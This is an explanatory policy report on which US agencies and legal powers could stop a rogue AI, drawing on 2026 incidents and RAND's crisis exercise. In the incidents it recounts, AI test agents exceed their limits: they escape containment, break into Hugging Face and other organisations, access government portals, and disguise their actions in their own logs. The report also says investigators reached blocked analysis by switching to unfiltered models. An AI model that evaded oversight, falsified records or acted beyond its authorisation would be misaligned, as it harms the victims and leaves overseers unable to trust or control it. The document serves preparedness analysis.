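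After OpenAI's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, a White House official told Reuters, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington, where he expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Department of Commerce, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). He was also there to press for the quick release of the company's latest model, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported.

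OpenAI names several partners in its response: outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face, and the maker of the storage software. None is a government agency. OpenAI may have left out some contacts, and the FBI does not usually publicise ongoing investigations. But the two companies' own staff or contractors took all the steps that the companies describe, from removing the agents to locking away the weights. The government did not need to order anything, because both companies wanted the attack to stop. It is still unknown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

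### What it took to investigate

METR's investigation gives an idea of what an agency would face if it had to check a company's account itself. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The researchers could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and often interpreted the attackers' actions charitably. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

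The records were not fully reliable either. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own logs, and about 7 per cent of the records contained actions that an agent had disguised. All the cases the researchers found were small and easy to spot. But OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored them, so the messages could have been altered before then, though the researchers think this unlikely. An agency could rely more on such logs if companies had to keep a copy where the agents could not reach it.

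OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It excluded its own response to the incident and could remove non-public information from the published findings, although the researchers could state whether anything important was missing. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge considering whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. None of this means their findings are wrong, but an inspector with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back and could have asked why the staff on call let the test continue in June.

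When Hugging Face's staff gave the attack logs to leading commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. It let them do in hours what would normally take days, and it kept the stolen passwords inside the company. METR's researchers had similar trouble with filters until OpenAI gave them a model version without the cybersecurity filters. An agency would be wise to have its own capable model ready before an emergency, especially since the rogue AI might come from the company whose models the agency uses to investigate.

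### Other incidents of 2026

Governments heard about some other cases long after they happened. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September. A 24-hour reporting rule would have brought the report forward by at least nine days, but it would not have shortened the six weeks or more that OpenAI took to find out.

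Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As at Hugging Face, the incident began in testing that was supposed to be harmless. This suggests that an agency should look at how companies test their models as well as at the products they release.

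In another case, agents filed visa applications on a US State Department website. Like the Medicare site, it belongs to the government, which has its own records of who uses its websites and could in principle notice such agents without help from their developer. This may be difficult in practice, because an application filed by an AI can look much like one filed by a person.

The table gives the main delays. The delays for Hugging Face come from the two companies' accounts.

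| Incident | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI staff investigate an alert about the test, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the test, 19 July | 22 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents break in, 11 July | Hugging Face has told law enforcement, by 16 July | At most 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents break in, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
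| Hugging Face | Security alert at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the test, 19 July | About 5½ hours |
| Hugging Face | Security alert at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down the last version it found, 29 July | 10 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Agent gains access, 18 June | Australian government receives a report, 10 September | 84 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI knows, August | Australian government receives a report, 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
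| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest tests involved, April | Anthropic discloses the breaches publicly, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

The shortest delay in the table is between OpenAI's July alert and its first attempt to stop the test. Once OpenAI's staff took an alert seriously, they acted within hours. Most of the delay came before that, when people did not know about the agents' behaviour or did not realise it was important. An agency that could order a shutdown in minutes would have made little difference to any of these cases unless it had also found out sooner.

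### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

For most of a week in July, nobody outside OpenAI could have known whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Schneier points out that if the model had come from a Chinese company, there would have been an international crisis. Current and former US officials had already faced a more extreme version of this problem in RAND's robot insurgency exercise.

The exercise is part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series of invented crises. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation from participants. The report on the robot insurgency, one of several RAND publishes on the series, covers only that scenario, which RAND ran four times over two months starting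 in spring 2025.

The four groups had 50 participants: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the last group had government experience, but only one of the 12 people in the third group did. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. Its list does not name the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Justice, which would be obvious candidates for much of the work, although both have offices in the intelligence community.

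In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

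### What the participants wanted to do

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to be ready for Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They saw that they could not prepare to confront China and ask for its help at the same time.

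They therefore looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were also more willing to take disruptive action when they feared further attacks.

Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telephone and internet connections, so the government would need another secure way to talk to companies and allies.

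### Where they got stuck

The hardest practical problem was shutting down only some systems. The participants did not want to turn everything off, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. For lack of anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers whole areas of the economy and is far too broad for deciding which machines to unplug first.

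They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down such systems and would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Two of the groups discussed building off-switches into products. Some participants thought the switches would have to be physical, because an AI that had taken over a machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others worried about security and civil rights, presumably because a government or a hacker could misuse the switches.

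The participants also wanted people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, but disagreed on where these analysts should work. Some favoured a team inside the government, while others preferred an arrangement with AI companies, where most of the experts work. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for the second view, because the companies identified the agents by comparing passwords and account names that only they had. But they did not do so until 20 July, about a week after one of them learned of the attack. A government team with access to both companies' records might have identified the agents sooner.

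Two groups also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

RAND's report does not recommend an agency to lead the response. Participants in its exercise asked for written plans and for abilities such as quick analysis and selective shutdown. They said the United States had not yet done the thinking needed to write such plans. The question of who should lead may have seemed less pressing because the participants were playing a committee of department heads, so everyone who would have to cooperate was already in the room.

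### How much the exercise can tell us

Four discussions among 50 people cannot show how a government would behave. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, and they did not have to face the consequences of their advice. RAND's staff also judged which themes mattered from notes of the discussions, and made small changes to the scenario between runs.

The scenario is also much more severe than anything that has happened. RAND deliberately emphasised the loss of control, and by the second half the AI had spread so far that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise skips the first hours after an escape, when a government would have more choices. Participants also learn after a week that AI agents are responsible, whereas in a real crisis officials might still be arguing about the cause or have got it wrong.

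The exercise gives stronger evidence of what officials lack. People with different backgrounds kept asking for the same things: a way to identify the attacker, a way to shut down some systems without shutting down all of them, and contacts at the companies that own the machines. Some participants had held senior government jobs, so it is a bad sign that the group did not know where to find these.

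RAND, a research organisation, ran the exercise, and the participants recommended shutdowns without carrying any out, so it was not a government drill of an AI shutdown. In future runs, RAND planned to give some groups either a ready-made plan to criticise or the ability to identify the attacker quickly, to see whether either helped. A government could go further by having the duty official phone a cloud provider at night, ask it to stop a harmless test program on its servers, and time how long it takes.

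## Who would be in charge in the United States today?

No US law or executive order makes one agency responsible for shutting down a rogue AI. Officials would most likely fall back on the arrangements for major cyberattacks, which divide the work among three bodies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues whoever is behind an attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies both with intelligence. None of the three has a general power to order a company to switch off an AI model. The closest the government has come to giving such an order was a letter from the Department of Commerce in June 2026.

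### The arrangements for major cyberattacks

President Obama set out this division of labour in *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (July 2016), usually known as Presidential Policy Directive 41. The FBI handles threat response, which includes collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and disrupting them. CISA handles asset response, which includes helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk. Government Technology reports a comparison with arson, in which the asset responders are the firefighters and the threat responders are the police.

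For an incident likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include companies and foreign governments. Committees of the National Security Council can convene the group, as can any two agencies that regularly deal with such incidents. The group has no commander, and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment. Directive 41 gives no agency new legal powers. If the group needs more than its members can provide, the lead agencies take the matter to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that answers to the National Security Council.

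It is less clear who would chair that committee. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the chair to the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The White House abolished that post in 2018, and Congress created a new one, the national cyber director, in 2021. CSC 2.0 (2026), the successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, is still asking for the director to have a real budget and authority.

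Directive 41 appears to still be in force, but the Trump administration has had it under review. In December 2024, CISA released a draft update of the response plan that accompanies it (Bracken, *CISA pitches updated cyber incident response plan as an ‘agile, actionable’ framework*, 2024). A year later, *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) described plans to re-examine the policies for responding to major foreign cyberattacks. The March 2026 strategy left specific directives to a later plan (Axios, *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term*, 2026). No replacement for Directive 41 seems to have become public since then, though a classified change is possible.

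### When there is no attacker

A rogue AI that broke into other people's computers would clearly fall under Directive 41. The directive's definition of a cyber incident covers any event on a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control, whether or not there is a human attacker. But an AI that broke into nothing and paid for its servers with money it had earned might not count. The definition also covers weaknesses in a company's internal controls that somebody could exploit, so officials could perhaps treat the developer's failure to contain its model as the incident. Otherwise they might have to wait until the AI did damage.

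The FBI would be responsible for stopping the AI, because it leads threat response, which includes taking measures against the immediate threat. The White House gave the FBI this role because major incidents often raise the possibility that a foreign government is involved. That reason would not apply once investigators knew that nobody was behind the AI, but the FBI would still have the investigators and the power to get warrants. Either the FBI or CISA could be responsible for removing copies of the AI from hacked computers, because each copy is both part of the threat, which the FBI pursues, and a problem on a victim's machine, which CISA handles.

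The rules on victims would also be poorly suited to a rogue AI. Under Directive 41, federal responders protect a victim's sensitive information and generally leave it to the victim to notify other affected companies and the public. If a rogue AI had attacked its own developer, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the developer would be both a victim and the source of the problem. It would then control information that other companies urgently need, and it might have commercial reasons to withhold some of it.

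A series of technical failures in November 2026 gave a small indication of how the three bodies would work together. Within about a week, Microsoft's services failed for hours, an air traffic control fault grounded flights nationwide, banks had problems, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The homeland security secretary, the FBI's deputy director and the director of national intelligence then testified together that these were separate faults connected with maintenance and technical changes, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. The secretary was "98% confident" that no adversary was responsible. The officials agreed on an explanation fairly quickly, but a rogue AI might be harder to identify than a maintenance fault because it could hide its traces. Officials would also have to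 decide how to respond while still looking for the cause.

### CISA

CISA can give binding orders, but only to civilian federal agencies. It used this power in December 2020, after hackers had planted a back door in network-management software made by SolarWinds. On a Sunday night, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected products and to report by noon the next day that they had. A response to a rogue AI would need to be about this fast. If the AI were running on Department of Agriculture computers, CISA could probably have them disconnected overnight.

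CISA can only offer companies advice and technical help. It could tell a cloud provider which accounts to close, but the provider could refuse. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not change this. Under the order, CISA must issue more binding directives for civilian federal systems and help the Treasury and the NSA set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The clearinghouse might make it harder for a rogue AI to break into computers, because companies would fix known flaws sooner.

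CISA has also become weaker. Axios reported that by March 2026 it had lost at least a third of its staff and its acting director had just moved to another job in the department. As of November, it had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025. CSC 2.0 recommends strengthening the agency and describes a more robust domestic response capacity as a clear need. The staff losses matter because, if an AI went rogue, CISA would need a lot of people to help many owners of hacked computers at once.

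### The FBI and the Justice Department

The FBI has the strongest legal tools of the three. It can ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize a server, even if it does not yet know who committed the crime. Without a judge's approval, it can also require a cloud provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while it applies for a court order. If somebody's life is in danger, the provider may hand over records voluntarily. These powers would meet much of the need for quick access to logs and customer details.

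The FBI can sometimes remove malicious software from private computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. Until 2016, it generally needed approval from a judge in each federal court district where the computers were. Since then, one judge has been able to authorise remote access to hacked computers across the country if they are in at least five districts.

The removal of a program called PlugX shows how this works. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had used it to control other people's computers, and one version spread by copying itself onto USB drives. The infected computers kept contacting a single internet address for instructions. In September 2023 a French security company, Sekoia, paid seven dollars to take over that address, which the hackers seem to have abandoned. Sekoia could then see infected computers all over the world contacting the address, and found that PlugX would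 delete itself if it received the right command.

French police organised an international clean-up of PlugX with Sekoia. The FBI tested the deletion command to make sure that it worked, did not otherwise disturb the computers and did not collect their contents. In August 2024 the Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, allowing it to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. When the department announced the operation later that month, it said about 4,258 computers and networks had been cleaned, and the FBI was notifying the owners through their internet providers.

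PlugX resembles a rogue AI in that copies of it were still running after the people behind them had apparently lost interest. In almost every other way it was an easier target. It had a built-in command for deleting itself, it contacted a single address that anyone could buy, and it did not change its behaviour when people began removing it. Even so, the US part of the operation took about five months. The FBI could move faster in an emergency, and judges can approve warrants by telephone, but it would first need a reliable way to delete the AI, and testing one on thousands of different computers takes time.

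It is also uncertain whether the law would apply. The rule on hacked computers requires an investigation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and if nobody intended the AI to break in, there may have been no crime under that act. A judge would probably still sign the warrant, because investigators could rarely rule out a human culprit at the start, but their case would weaken as evidence accumulated that there was none. The June 2026 order does not solve this problem because, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), it directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, so it also depends on there being a human user.

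A warrant to search a company's servers also doesn't require the company to help. Courts can order a third party to provide technical help in carrying out a warrant, but the limits of that power are unclear. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so the higher courts never ruled on the order. An AI company ordered to track down every copy of its own model might object as Apple did, although it would have far more to lose by refusing.

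The investigators' own systems may not be safe either. Business Standard's *Hackers reportedly breach US Air Force's flagship cloud computing platform* describes apparent intrusions in autumn 2026 into the FBI's national crime database and a system that the intelligence director's office uses to analyse public information. An AI that could break into similar systems might read the plans for shutting it down.

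### CAISI and the June 2026 order

Most of the government's civilian experts in testing AI models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Under voluntary agreements with the main developers, CAISI tests models before release to see how useful they would be in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Its staff could help tell a rogue AI from one that a criminal is using, because they may have tested the same model. But CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, and a company can end its agreement.

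CAISI is also very small. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that it has a staff of roughly 30 and less than $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has three times as many people. CAISI has no permanent director. A team this size could advise the FBI during an emergency, but it could hardly staff a control room around the clock and also examine the evidence.

The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a system for assessing models before release. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the government measures a model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks administered by the NSA. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order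 Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

These assessments could give the government a head start, since officials would already know roughly how well an escaped model could hack. But a review tied to release leaves a large gap, because a developer may run a research model internally for months without planning to release it. The models mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face were research models that OpenAI was testing internally.

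The government also hasn't settled who does the assessing. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the request of the White House, which said it would conflict with the coming order. Gold's sources said the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies. Some officials want the NSA to run the tests. Others say that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. Some people have also suggested moving CAISI to another department or into the White House.

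A White House official told CNN that the president's team was working closely together, and administration officials defend involving several departments by saying that AI affects so many industries. Involving several departments is reasonable for writing policy but more worrying in an emergency, because the dispute has cut the government's AI testers off from the agencies that would need their advice.

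### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government did get a leading AI model taken offline. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. It had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse, earlier that week. The company switched both models off for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. According to the same article, a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Department of Commerce.

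The department used export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The controls can also apply inside the country, since letting a foreign national use a controlled technology may count as exporting it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

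The government was worried about misuse. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method uncover a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. It complied, but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from being released. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department later lifted the controls and that access began returning on 1 July.

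So the government can have a model withdrawn within about a day, even when the company thinks the evidence is poor. But the directive only covered foreigners' access. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it did not try to sort its customers by nationality, and a company that could sort them might have kept serving Americans. The directive also did not require Anthropic to stop running the models on its own computers, where a rogue AI might well start. Closing customers' accounts would not affect copies on other machines either. Export controls would be useful for getting a quick response from a developer, but they are poorly suited to the rest of the work of shutting down and containing a rogue AI.

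### Emergency powers

The president has broader powers in an emergency. Three laws come up most often, and Congress wrote all of them for other purposes.

When people talk about an "internet kill switch", they mean Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close radio stations in almost any kind of national emergency. But the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wire communication soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with telephones and telegraphs in mind.

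Section 706 could plausibly cover internet cables and exchange points, so it would be the natural legal basis for the internet shutdown that Vermeer considered. Whether it covers data centres is more doubtful, since they mainly compute rather than carry messages. It is also unclear whether a rogue AI with no country behind it could count as a threat of war. No president has used section 706 to close part of the internet, so the courts have not ruled on either question.

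The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, and allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. Presidents mostly use it to increase production of goods, such as ventilators in 2020, but the Commerce Department's rules under the act also allow directives that stop production or forbid the use of particular facilities. Such a directive might forbid a cloud provider to run certain servers. The act also protects companies from liability for obeying an order, which would help if a provider feared lawsuits from its customers.

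In 2023, President Biden used another part of the act to make developers report on their most powerful models, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. But nobody has used the allocation power to switch off software, and a company could argue that allocating computing power means directing it to a better use, not shutting it down. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so the act is an awkward basis for a permanent plan.

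The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The government already uses it to sanction foreign hackers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* explains. The president has extended the emergency that authorizes those sanctions to 1 April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), and would not need to declare a new one if the threat from a rogue AI fitted the existing declaration.

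The act might not cover a rogue AI. The threat has to come at least in large part from outside the country, and the property has to involve some foreign interest. An American model running on American servers meets neither condition. In June 2025 Trump also limited the cyber sanctions to "foreign malicious actors", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump cyber executive order aims to amend ‘problematic’ parts of Biden, Obama* (2025). The act would be more useful if the AI had moved abroad or was paying its bills through a foreign shell company, because the Treasury could then freeze the money and forbid American providers to deal with the company.

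A president might also act first and argue the law later. President Truman did this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. A rogue AI would probably be stopped, or spread beyond reach, long before a court could rule. Legal uncertainty would therefore do most of its harm in the first hours, when a company's lawyers have to decide whether to obey an order. Officials could reduce that uncertainty by drafting the orders in advance and choosing the statute that each would rely on.

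### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Other members include Vice President JD Vance, cabinet secretaries, heads of regulators and advisers from industry.

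The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how the government should oversee it. The News International's *Trump names Jay Clayton to lead new White House 'Super Intelligence' task*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the force's charter, adds that the force will review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the response "under existing authorities". No published account of the charter mentions a power to order a shutdown. If the force keeps to existing authorities, its report could settle who uses which power, but it could not create a new one. Congress would have to do that. Several bills are before Congress, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported on 19 November that there had been little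 movement.

Clayton has made incident reporting a priority. On 17 October he said that the force was considering requiring developers to report incidents, MeriTalk (2026) reported. As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. "We immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a recurrence, he said. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he added, even if the AI acted independently.

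Holding the developer responsible gives it a strong reason to prevent an escape, and the FTC is already investigating AI companies over such incidents, according to Townhall (2026). But the threat of punishment is less useful during an emergency, because it may make the developer slower to admit that it needs help. A reporting rule would work better if it gave some protection to companies that came forward early.

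The choice of leaders is a little odd for emergency work. The director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies but has no general power to give orders to companies. Under Directive 41, his office only supports the others. None of the four leaders runs the FBI, CISA or the Department of Commerce, which would have to do most of the work. But Clayton has the president's attention, and during an emergency a call from him might get a company to act sooner than a formal letter from an agency it had never dealt with.

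### What has changed since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. It noted that the government's *National Preparedness Report* on disaster readiness did not include risks from AI. Seven of its ten recommendations bear closely on stopping a rogue AI. The table shows the situation in November 2026, as far as it is publicly known.

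| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| More expertise and awareness of the threat | Awareness has grown a lot. CAISI tests leading models but has about 30 staff. |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access for independent evaluators, who would not be government inspectors. |
| A unit for AI emergencies | None. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and will make recommendations. |
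| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Still in dispute. |
| Plans for particular emergencies, with triggers | None published. |
| Regular drills | Officials have taken part in RAND's exercises. No government drill of an AI shutdown is known. |
| A hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies | None announced. |

The government has made the most progress on assessing what AI models can do, and very little on deciding how to respond if one escapes. This is partly because testing fits into the normal process of releasing a product, and companies benefit from it. An emergency plan, by contrast, helps only if an emergency happens, and writing one requires departments to agree on who defers to whom.

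In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, an AI company hands much of its research over to its own model, which becomes steadily better at deceiving its supervisors. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Today, such an employee could call the FBI or CISA, since Directive 41 requires their departments to publish contact details for reporting cyber incidents. However, the agency would probably ask which computers had been hacked, and there might not be any yet.

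## Could the US military or its cybercrime centre take the job?

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a cybercrime centre, but its work is forensics and training. US Cyber Command holds the military's power to disrupt other people's computers, and works mainly against foreign targets. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence from foreign networks and protects the government's classified ones. Together they could do a lot against a rogue AI abroad, but inside the United States, where one would be quite likely to start, they could do little except help civilian agencies.

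### The Cyber Crime Center

People who guess that a defence cybercrime unit should do the job are in effect describing the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3). The Department of the Air Force has run it since 1998, and it is based in Linthicum Heights, Maryland. Under an earlier director, it had about 500 staff, mostly civilians and contractors, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *DC3 works closely with Ft. Meade cyber units*.

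DC3's laboratory examines computers and other devices for military investigators. It examined 2,112 terabytes of data in the year covered by DC3's *2025 Annual Report*, and 28 per cent of the examinations involved crimes against children. In one case, technicians rebuilt two storage servers and recovered 33 terabytes. They could use the same skills to find out where a rogue AI had sent copies of itself, even if they had only damaged machines to work from.

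DC3's analysts have also traced $18.7 billion in digital assets since July 2023, which has helped police arrest criminals and freeze cryptocurrency accounts. Tracing money is probably the most useful thing DC3 could do against a rogue AI, because an AI that cannot pay its bills will lose its rented servers. But other agencies have to freeze the accounts that DC3 finds.

Defence contractors also report cyber incidents to DC3 when these affect military information on their unclassified networks. An AI company with defence contracts might therefore already have to tell DC3 about a rogue AI that reached such information. An escape from a research cluster that held no military data would probably not have to be reported. Outside researchers report security flaws in the department's systems through a separate DC3 programme.

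None of this gives the centre the power to stop anything. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent (EA) for the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3)* (2010), the directive that governs the centre, describes it as a support activity for law enforcement and counterintelligence. The directive lists forensics, training and information sharing among its functions, but not giving orders to companies or breaking into computers. The armed services' own detectives remain responsible for criminal cases. A DC3 fact sheet (2026) mentions a "Special Capabilities Group" without explaining what it does, but the group belongs to a directorate meant to strengthen other bodies' operations.

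DC3 would still be a good partner for whichever agency leads. The directive lets it work for other government agencies for a fee, so the FBI could hire it without a new law. It also has an office in Japan and a project with French police and cyber organisations, which might save time if copies of the AI were found in either country.

### US Cyber Command

Cyber Command is the military headquarters for operations on computer networks. Its Cyber National Mission Force tracks and disrupts foreign hackers who threaten the country. The main legal basis for its operations is section 394 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. Under this section, the secretary of defense conducts cyber operations, "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies. The section mentions attacks by a foreign power as one example of what the military may respond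 to, so it could plausibly also cover a rogue AI with no government behind it.

Congress has been more specific about some opponents. A 2018 provision covers campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, and a 2022 provision covers attacks by any foreign power on the government or critical infrastructure. Both concern operations in "foreign cyberspace". In 2023 Congress added Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the border. None of these provisions fits an AI that nobody controls. The president could still rely on section 394 or on the constitutional powers of a commander-in-chief, but government lawyers would have to be willing to say that one of them applied. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) describes the domestic rules on military cyber operations as open to "numerous interpretations".

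Section 394 does not authorise any particular operation, so somebody has to approve each one. Until 2018, the White House usually did. That year President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which let the Defense Department start operations without asking the White House, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The Biden administration reviewed the policy. The current rules are classified, so it is unclear whether the defense secretary alone could approve an attack on a rogue AI or would need the president's approval.

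Congress would not cause much delay, because the defence secretary has until 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation to notify its defence committees. Secret military operations also avoid the covert action procedure, which requires the president to sign a written finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that the legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and section 394 puts secret military cyber operations in that category.

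Cyber Command's best-known operations suggest that it is better at interrupting a hostile network than at removing one. Around the 2018 midterm elections, it briefly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. In autumn 2020 it reportedly attacked TrickBot, a criminal botnet, by sending the hijacked computers false settings that stopped them contacting the criminals' servers. Microsoft separately used a US court order to have many of those servers disabled. The criminals set up new ones and kept TrickBot going for more than a year.

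A rogue AI could be harder to interrupt than TrickBot, because its copies might not depend on any central server. There may be more successful operations that the public has never heard of. The secretary sends Congress a yearly report on the purpose and effects of every named operation, but decides how much of it to classify.

The military's abilities are also changing quickly. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes plans for agents that would find and disable targets with little human oversight. It also reports experts' warnings that the agents could harm civilian networks in the process. Such agents would be a step towards the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer considered, and might be just as hard to control.

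For now, the Army's cyber branch keeps its AI agents under human supervision. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). He was describing his own programme, and his claim is about analysis. If it holds up, the military could search a rogue AI's traces much faster than a team of people, but it would still need to obtain those traces.

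### The National Security Agency

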